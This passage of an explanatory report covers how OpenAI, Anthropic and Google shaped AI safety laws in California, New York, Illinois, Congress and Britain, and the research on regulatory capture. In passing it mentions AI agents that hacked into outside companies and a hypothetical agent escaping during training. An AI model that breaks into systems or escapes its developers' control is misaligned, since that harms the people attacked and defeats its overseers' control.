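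Anthropic therefore supported transparency first. If developers had to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower and better rules. Amodei now says the risks are clear enough for binding regulation, and gives the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as the main example.

The history of the EU AI Act supports his view. The 2021 proposal set rules according to how AI is used and barely addressed general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for the models behind it.

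His argument is less convincing against SB 1047, which would have required developers to write their own safety plans, follow them and have an auditor check that they did, without prescribing which tests to run. A developer could have added new risks to its plan as it discovered them. The bill would also have imposed duties before training began. In November 2026 Amodei asked for something similar, because a model can go wrong or be stolen while it is still inside the company. The state agency that Anthropic wanted to remove in 2024 would have had less power than the federal agency Amodei now wants.

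Anthropic may simply have learned more in those two years. In October 2024, a month after the veto, it published an essay urging governments to act on AI risks within eighteen months. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing followed twenty months later, so Anthropic did not use its uncertainty as an excuse to delay forever. But its caution meant forgoing the audits in SB 1047, which would have started about half a year before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into outside companies. An auditor might not have prevented the break-ins, but would at least have been examining OpenAI's safety procedures.

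### California's SB 53

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which kept the transparency provisions of his first bill. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It requires no audits and creates no new liability for catastrophes.

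Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI sent him a letter that did not mention the bill by name. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company recommended that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had committed to both. It argued that this would avoid duplicate requirements, and that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need secret information and national security expertise.

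The argument about expertise is sound, but the proposal would have left California with little to enforce. Suppose OpenAI had agreed to let a federal agency test its models for biological risk, and later failed to tell California about an agent that escaped during training. Under the proposal, the testing agreement could have counted as compliance with all of California's frontier rules, including the duty to report the escape. OpenAI could also have ended the agreement at any time. The EU code is a better substitute because it is backed by a binding law, but European regulators have no particular duty to protect Californians.

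The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. California may let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company can't use this exception to avoid publishing its safety framework.

Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture. He warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to. However, SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so it seems unlikely to erase OpenAI's lead over China.

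Calvin says that OpenAI worked to weaken the bill, and OpenAI subpoenaed him while he was campaigning for it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics. But the subpoena also asked about SB 53, a question that is hard to explain as part of the lawsuit. By April 2026, however, an OpenAI spokesperson was citing the company's collaboration with California legislators as evidence of its support for safety rules, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

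Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law required few changes from it. But the endorsement helped legislators answer the claim that no frontier company could accept the bill. Trade associations that represent Google opposed the bill, though Google did not lead the public fight over it.

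### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The first version required safety plans and incident reports, and prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it in December. The final version follows SB 53 closely, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

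Calvin says that OpenAI caused much of this by pressing Hochul to copy California. OpenAI's Chris Lehane gave Politico a similar account, saying that he and his colleagues had particular success in shaping both states' laws through the governors, who worried that their states would lose part of the AI economy if the laws were too strict.

Anthropic also had reservations about the first version. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the bill seemed too broad and might expose small companies to multimillion-dollar fines over technicalities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law, and Amodei now lists it among the laws Anthropic helped pass.

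A year after Clark's comments, Amodei asked Congress for a power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. New York's legislature had already voted for a simpler version, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Anthropic did less to save it than one would expect from a company that would soon call such a power essential, although its view of the danger changed a great deal in the meantime.

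### Illinois's SB 315

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for a catastrophe, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been protected only if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. The protection would have extended to cases in which a model helped someone make biological or nuclear weapons.

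A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have owed damages for an accident that injured 99 people but nothing for one that killed a thousand. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on whether a company was at fault.

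Anthropic opposed the bill, even though the liability shield would have protected the company too. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable for some harms to children.

At first OpenAI defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield. But the shield was the main thing the bill offered, and nothing in it enforced the duty to publish a safety plan, so it is hard to say what else OpenAI could have been supporting. Someone at the company may have endorsed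 the bill without reading it carefully.

OpenAI then endorsed a third bill, SB 315, which Anthropic says it was the first AI company to support. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It resembles the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits of large AI developers. Employees can report dangers anonymously, and the company must update them monthly on its response.

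The audits surprised even Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He thought OpenAI seemed to have deliberately changed its approach in Illinois after realising that its earlier one was not working. In the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, praised the law because the state would not have to rely on the companies' own claims.

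OpenAI's support for SB 315 is the best evidence that its conduct has moved closer to its appeals, but the law is mild. Auditors check whether a company meets the law's requirements, but each company writes most of its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits do not begin until 2028. SB 1047 would have started them two years earlier. The maximum fine is $3 million, which Anthropic earned about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company that broke the law would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

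Lehane has been open about what OpenAI gets from these laws. He calls his strategy "reverse federalism," in which enough large states pass nearly identical laws to create a national standard without Congress. He took the idea from the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists persuaded many states to pass similar laws that privacy advocates considered too weak. He also told Politico that government oversight gives the public confidence in AI, which matters to a company facing growing opposition and the possibility of harsher laws.

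### Federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a national law or policy blocks or overrides state laws. How much power it leaves to the states varies. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can require employers to pay more. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating fares. A federal AI law could work either way, and most of the argument is about which approach it should take.

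The industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China, as *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains. Companies do face some duplication. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, but a developer can obey both laws by reporting everything within 72 hours. State rules would cause more trouble if they contradicted each other or if each state required its own audit. Fifty audits at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.125 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion. The company could afford this, but its safety researchers would have to spend much of their time answering auditors' questions.

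Preemption would also remove rules that the companies dislike. There is no general federal law on frontier safety, so the state laws are the main binding American rules on catastrophic risk. If Congress overrode them and put nothing in their place, the companies would be left with their own promises. A company that wanted only a single national standard should be willing to accept a federal law at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

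In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plans, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government access to their models and knowledge. In return, they would get relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781 that year. Google also asked the government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for more government testing and tighter export controls, but did not request preemption.

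OpenAI's proposal to the White House is the clearest conflict between its appeals and its conduct. Seven months earlier, it had opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should make the rules. But when the White House asked for suggestions, OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state laws without binding the companies. President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's order on AI oversight, so OpenAI may have thought that a request for mandatory rules would fail. It could still have asked for them, as it had in 2023.

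In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium contained no federal safety rules. Altman told a Senate committee that month that OpenAI would struggle to comply with fifty sets of regulations and that he wanted a single, light federal framework. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

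Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the New York Times, calling it far too blunt for a technology that changes so quickly. He proposed a national transparency standard, which he said could replace state laws once it existed. In 2025 he therefore objected to preemption without a federal law, but he would accept some preemption in exchange for a fairly modest federal law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

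Republican leaders tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act a little over a week later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

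By 2026 supporters of preemption were offering more in return. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is much shorter than ten, but still a long time in AI. Three years before the draft, GPT-4 had been out for three months and was the best model on the market.

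The September draft from Senate negotiators would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

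Anthropic had doubts about talks that might produce a power to block models, even though Amodei had asked for one in June. The reason may be who would write the standards. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and if the industry decides what is reasonable, the duty may add little to what companies already do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made a similar point in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards, and not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

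OpenAI had still changed its position since March 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption. It now supported talks about binding duties, which we think is a real concession. It would be a larger one if OpenAI also accepted a federal law that let states go further.

### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was working with, both said the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

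That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would reportedly require safety reviews of advanced AI. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

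Cruz could block the bill alone, so no other senator had to vote on it and the companies did not have to fight it. We can therefore learn little from its failure about how much support it had, and less about the companies than we can from the state laws. Six of the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord that day.

Warner had complained two weeks earlier that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment", as ABC News reported. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, doubted it would act even then, pointing out that it could not pass a budget.

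In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, so Congress is now much less likely to override state laws outright. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for 2027, but it would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei wrote in a November essay that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, which Parekh notes puts him directly at odds with the administration. This is a stronger position than he took in 2025, when he was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws. For now the executive order stands, Congress has not preempted the state laws, and Crowell & Moring think that California, New York and Illinois have essentially created a national framework.

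Lehane's strategy has therefore weakened the industry's best argument for preemption. If the three states' laws are nearly the same, companies no longer face much of a patchwork of rules on catastrophic risk, and a federal ceiling would mainly prevent states from passing stricter ones.

### The companies' positions

The companies' support has usually come late, after legislators had removed the clauses that companies disliked most. This could mean that they wanted workable rules and helped to improve them, or that they gave in once some law was certain to pass and claimed credit for it. Anthropic's rejection of the Illinois liability shield is hard to explain as giving in, because no law forced it to turn down protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to the White House would have replaced binding rules with voluntary ones, which is hard to reconcile with wanting workable rules. Google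 has made fewer public statements about the state bills, so its motives are harder to judge.

| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Opposed a high-risk label for general-purpose models | Wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that apply models | No known position on the 2022 amendment | In force since August 2024 |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed with reservations | Signed | Published July 2025 |
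| SB 1047, California | Opposed | Objected | Sought a weaker bill, then gave cautious support | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Asked the state to accept federal or EU agreements instead | Trade associations opposed it | Endorsed | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Sought a law like California's and welcomed the result | No known position | Criticised the first version and welcomed the last | Signed December 2025 |
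| SB 3444, Illinois | Supported, then disowned the liability shield | No known position | Opposed | Gave way to SB 315 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Endorsed | No known position | Endorsed | Signed July 2026 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | Wanted one light federal framework | Lobbyists acting for it supported the moratorium | Opposed | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Senate Commerce Committee talks | Most supportive | No known position | Sceptical | Stalled in September 2026 |

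## What governments gain, and how advice becomes influence

Chris Lehane shaped two state laws by talking to governors who feared losing part of the AI economy. Any large company can get a hearing because it brings jobs and investment. A frontier AI company also has knowledge that officials need, which it can trade for a part in writing the rules. The resulting law may serve the public better, or it may mainly suit the company.

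### How the exchange works

Suppose a health minister wants to know whether an AI model due out next month could help someone make a pathogen. Her staff cannot try the model because it exists only on the developer's computers, and few of them would know how to test it. The developer has a team of biologists who have spent weeks testing the model, so the developer offers her a briefing.

The minister learns something that no university could have told her, and she can tell voters that she is dealing with the problem. The developer gets her attention before any law is drafted. Over several meetings, its staff explain which dangers matter most, how to measure them and what a responsible company does about them. When her officials draft a rule, they start from those explanations because they have no others. If the ministry also buys the developer's model, it will be less keen on a rule that delays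 the next version.

This can favour the developer even if nobody lies. Suppose it ran ten tests and the model did badly in two. If the minister sees only the other eight, she gets the wrong impression even though every figure is correct. The choice of subject matters too, since a briefing about pathogens leaves less time for jobs or copyright.

The AI industry is unusually open to this kind of influence. Dickinson lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: fast innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Lawmakers who realise how little they know ask people who know more and have a stake in the answer. But a legislator who wrote a rule on testing frontier models without consulting anyone who had tested one would probably write a bad rule.

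### The White House, the Senate and Downing Street

Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft on 4 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Congress was not close to passing a law on it, and the administration wanted quick action from companies it had few powers to compel. Harris told them they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. The companies wanted to be partners in whatever rules came next, and Altman told reporters afterwards that everyone was "surprisingly on the same page".

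The companies agreed to let hackers test their models in public that August, and eleven weeks after the meeting they made their first voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments let President Biden announce progress without waiting for Congress. The companies had negotiated the terms themselves and faced no penalty for breaking them.

The evening before his Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman dined with about 60 members of the House and showed them ChatGPT. At the hearing he proposed an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. In a friendly exchange, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman himself would be qualified to run it, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy also asked for help in choosing who would regulate Altman's company, and Altman offered to send some suggestions.

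Industry witnesses disagreed that day. IBM's Christina Montgomery, testifying beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a position quoted at length in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, also testified and, like Altman, wanted a new agency. The senators' interest in one therefore cannot be attributed to Altman alone.

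In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that included licensing by an independent body. Congress never passed it. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model. Although he had gained a reputation for asking for regulation, OpenAI never had to apply for a licence.

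The British government changed its language quickly. In March 2023 it published a white paper that promised a light, "pro-innovation" approach with no new regulator and paid little attention to catastrophic risk. After Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, the official statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The executives probably contributed to the change. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, had left Google at the start of May to warn about the same danger, and officials could also have learned of it from the press.

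In June, Sunak said he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. That month he also announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. A couple of weeks later, OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office.

### Bletchley Park

Sunak held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to study those models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before their release, though the agreement was not legally binding.

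A week before the summit, Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He had also said the companies should not mark their own homework. A testing institute without legal powers satisfied both concerns. It also suited the companies, which would get free help finding faults from an institute that could not force them to act on its findings.

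More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people whose work and rights AI would affect most. But Elon Musk attended, and Sunak interviewed him on stage on the second evening. Prime ministers seldom interview businessmen, and the choice suggests Sunak thought he could gain a lot of prestige from Musk.

But the summit also gave governments a source of advice outside any company. They asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to lead an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. He and about 100 other experts published it in January 2025.

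### Testing unreleased models

The companies were slow to give governments access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading laboratories had not let the British institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so that June, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

OpenAI's agreement became public eight days after Jason Kwon wrote to oppose SB 1047. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats agreements like this as a sign that the industry had persuaded the government to follow its lead, and contrasts them with the industry's fight against even a narrow law. The timing is consistent with both that reading and Kwon's stated view that national security experts, not a state, should do this work. The two explanations differ on whether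 OpenAI would accept mandatory federal tests, and we can't tell that from a voluntary agreement.

The tests have made users safer, though no law required the tests or the fixes that followed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's defences against biological misuse.

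We know this mostly because OpenAI chose to announce it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that the British institute, citing security and intellectual property, often does not publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them. The secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed report on how to get round a safeguard would help criminals. But it leaves the public relying on the company to disclose what the institute found. Yew and Judge worry that the institutes could end up persuading people that a private system of safety is good enough.

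The institutes also have to serve whichever government is in office. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact within the government. A body with that job has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, especially if they can stop sending it models.

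Even so, Britain now depends less on what the companies tell it. In May 2023, Sunak had hardly anyone in his government who could check what three executives told him. When Andy Burnham questioned two of the same men in November 2026, he also had findings from government researchers to read to Parliament.

### Contracts, and the dispute with the Pentagon

Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar. The two companies presumably expect to gain in other ways. Civil servants who use Claude every day will find it harder to give up, and they may think of Anthropic more as a supplier than as a company to regulate.

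Anthropic soon discovered the risk of having such a customer. It was the first frontier company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use.

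Late in February Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline to drop the two restrictions. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make the company cooperate. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the other as essential to them. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

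Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks. Altman said it contained the same two limits, though critics doubted that the wording would enforce them, and he later conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal mattered much less to the Pentagon once a competitor was ready to replace it. The race between AI companies makes it hard for any one of them to refuse a customer, just as it makes it hard to slow down.

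The $200 million contract mattered little to Anthropic, which earned that much about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The label was more dangerous because the Pentagon's other suppliers might have to stop using Claude in their military work. A bank that falls out with Anthropic can switch to another supplier, but it can't require other banks to switch.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the wider argument that followed over whether AI should control lethal weapons, what "any lawful use" permits, and who should decide. Congress had left these questions open, so a company and a government department were settling them in a contract. Lin's court later gave Anthropic most of what it wanted, and an appeals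 panel upheld the label in September.

In the same month, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House Accord. The administration called Anthropic a supply-chain risk but still wanted its signature, and Anthropic still wanted to take part in its discussions. Even after seven months in court, neither could easily do without the other.

Anthropic's conduct is evidence that it will give up some access for a principle. Its competitors have seen what a company can lose by doing so, and they might hesitate before giving the government unwelcome advice.

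### What researchers have found

Most influence happens in private, so researchers have to study it indirectly. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts who had seen some of it. They conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

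| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Sharing some facts and withholding others | 9 |
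| Status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |

One expert complained that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A critic may be right about the policy and still lose the argument because the other side produces all the numbers. A former congressional staffer described a more ordinary case, a cryptocurrency hearing where a company's experts, some of them former officials, mixed useful information with points that served their employer. The staffer thought their expertise was real. Such advice is harder to deal with than a lie because a legislator who rejected it would lose the useful information too.

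People can take influence with them when they change jobs. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft. Microsoft became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This could be a coincidence. Experts disagreed about how much such moves had mattered in AI so far.

Most of the experts had the opposite fear from David Sacks. They worried that companies would end up with weak rules or none, or with rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Only three discussed the use of regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. This doesn't refute Sacks's theory, because Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and start-ups might have complained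 more about their larger rivals. The experts also spoke before most of the state bills had reached a vote.

The counts in the table show how many experts mentioned a channel, but they don't measure how much it changed any law. People who have just read a list of channels will also mention more of them. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured.

Leach studied public agenda-setting in six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped about 15 hours of testimony into themes, and three ideas kept coming up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it.

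Her best example is a change of wording between the two hearings. In the first, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. In the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. He also said he did not expect anyone to pause AI development, although two witnesses at that hearing had signed the call for a pause. If senators believe that nobody can slow AI development, they are unlikely to write a law to slow it.

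But the hearings show only that senators and executives shared certain assumptions. The executives may have persuaded the senators, or both groups may have picked up the ideas elsewhere, and Leach has no comparison that would show which happened. She also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 simply as industry representatives. The others included academics, media executives and former employees who had come to criticise their old companies.

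When an American agency considers a new rule, it usually has to invite public comment. A company with a large research staff could overwhelm the agency with technical material that nobody else can match, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested for this in 2,664 substantial comments about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared comments of the same length.

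In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses, which relied heavily on websites. Tran and colleagues noted that these citation habits fit badly with the companies' own calls for evidence-based policy. They also found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators.

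A comment that cites few sources can still be influential. An agency may give a comment more weight because it comes from Google. Tran and colleagues did not measure what the agencies did with the comments, and few of the proposals had become rules. A company that can meet the president also has less need to support its case with citations in a public comment.

The public comments might be the least revealing place to look. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the careful argument to their associations. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for more than half of all the cases in which commenters cited their own work, and those 38 included universities and advocacy groups as well as companies.

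Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had gathered while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the first international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The most common justification for industry's position, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

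The results depend a good deal on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in their own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a normal method, but another pair of readers might have settled them differently.

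The list also counts some things as capture that most people would call something else. Breaking copyright law, for example, is wrong, but it doesn't change the law. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these methods changed a rule, but they still urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The 249 instances can help an investigator decide where to look, but they can't support that conclusion by themselves.

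### Safety science as an argument against law

Yew and Judge noticed that companies' own safety policies describe their tests as rigorous enough to decide whether a model is safe to release, but that the companies call the science of testing "nascent" when a legislature proposes to make testing compulsory. OpenAI used the word in comments to the US government in 2023, and Amodei used it in his 2024 letter about SB 1047 to argue against detailed early rules. On this view, more research will always be needed before a law, and in the meantime the research makes the voluntary system look more respectable.

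The two claims are compatible up to a point. A doctor might trust a new blood test enough to order a scan, but object to a law requiring every hospital to treat patients based on it. But this supports a flexible law like SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests, more than it supports having no law.

Both companies have since accepted some compulsory checks, but the argument helped them during the years when laws were easiest to shape. Yew and Judge do not say the tests are useless, and a test can protect the public while also helping a company avoid a law. They analyse arguments and do not measure effects.

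Companies can use other safety features in the same way. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that privacy technology would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to its data. Privacy is a good reason to limit who sees personal data, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that doesn't want to share its data with anyone.

### When influence becomes capture

All of this is influence, and a healthy government is open to influence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard for capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Anyone alleging capture must show what the public interest required, that regulation repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

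To show that a company influenced a decision, an investigator needs to know what the government would have done without the company's involvement, as well as whether the company liked the result. A fire code that requires sprinklers pleases sprinkler makers, but it might have passed without their help. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observe that generations of research have found correlations between official decisions and what interested parties wanted, but that scholars still struggle to demonstrate capture itself.

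The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested checking whether officials are carrying out the laws Congress has passed. This works well when an agency stops enforcing a safety law after meeting with the industry, but it is little help with American frontier AI, where people are still arguing about whether Congress should pass such a law.

Europe offers a better test, because anyone can compare the EU's code of practice with the AI Act's stated purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that successive drafts of the code weakened the protections for human rights until they became optional. To prove capture, a critic would still have to show that companies caused the change, and that the drafters did not simply decide that rights belonged elsewhere in the law.

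New York's RAISE Act comes closest in the United States. Lehane has said that OpenAI shaped the law through the governor, whose changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines. This is good evidence that OpenAI intended to influence the law, acted to do so, and wanted the shift that followed. The dispute is about whether that shift harmed the public. Someone who thought the first version was vague and unworkable would say that OpenAI helped fix it.

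A single law also cannot show that regulation repeatedly moves in the industry's direction. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI and Google objected, and its successor was milder. But Illinois then added mandatory audits with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Washington, the companies' influence is hard to separate from the views of a president who opposed regulation before they asked him to, and from the fact that Congress passes few laws on any subject.

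Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The record better supports a claim of weak capture in some places than a claim that the industry controls AI policy. People should be careful with the stronger charge, partly because it is useful to those who make it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests, and list OpenAI's critics in venture capital among the examples. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* adds that scholars have looked for an objective way to identify capture without finding one.

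Better records would help more than a better definition. Journalists could compare OpenAI's private requests on the EU AI Act with Altman's speeches only because a freedom-of-information request produced the company's white paper. If governments published the drafts that companies send them and the dates of their meetings, outsiders could see which of the companies' words ended up in the law. Wei and colleagues also recommend paying for technical staff in government and for research independent of the industry. Officials who can run their own tests still have reason to listen to a company, but they can also find out about tests it left out.

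## Lobbying and election spending

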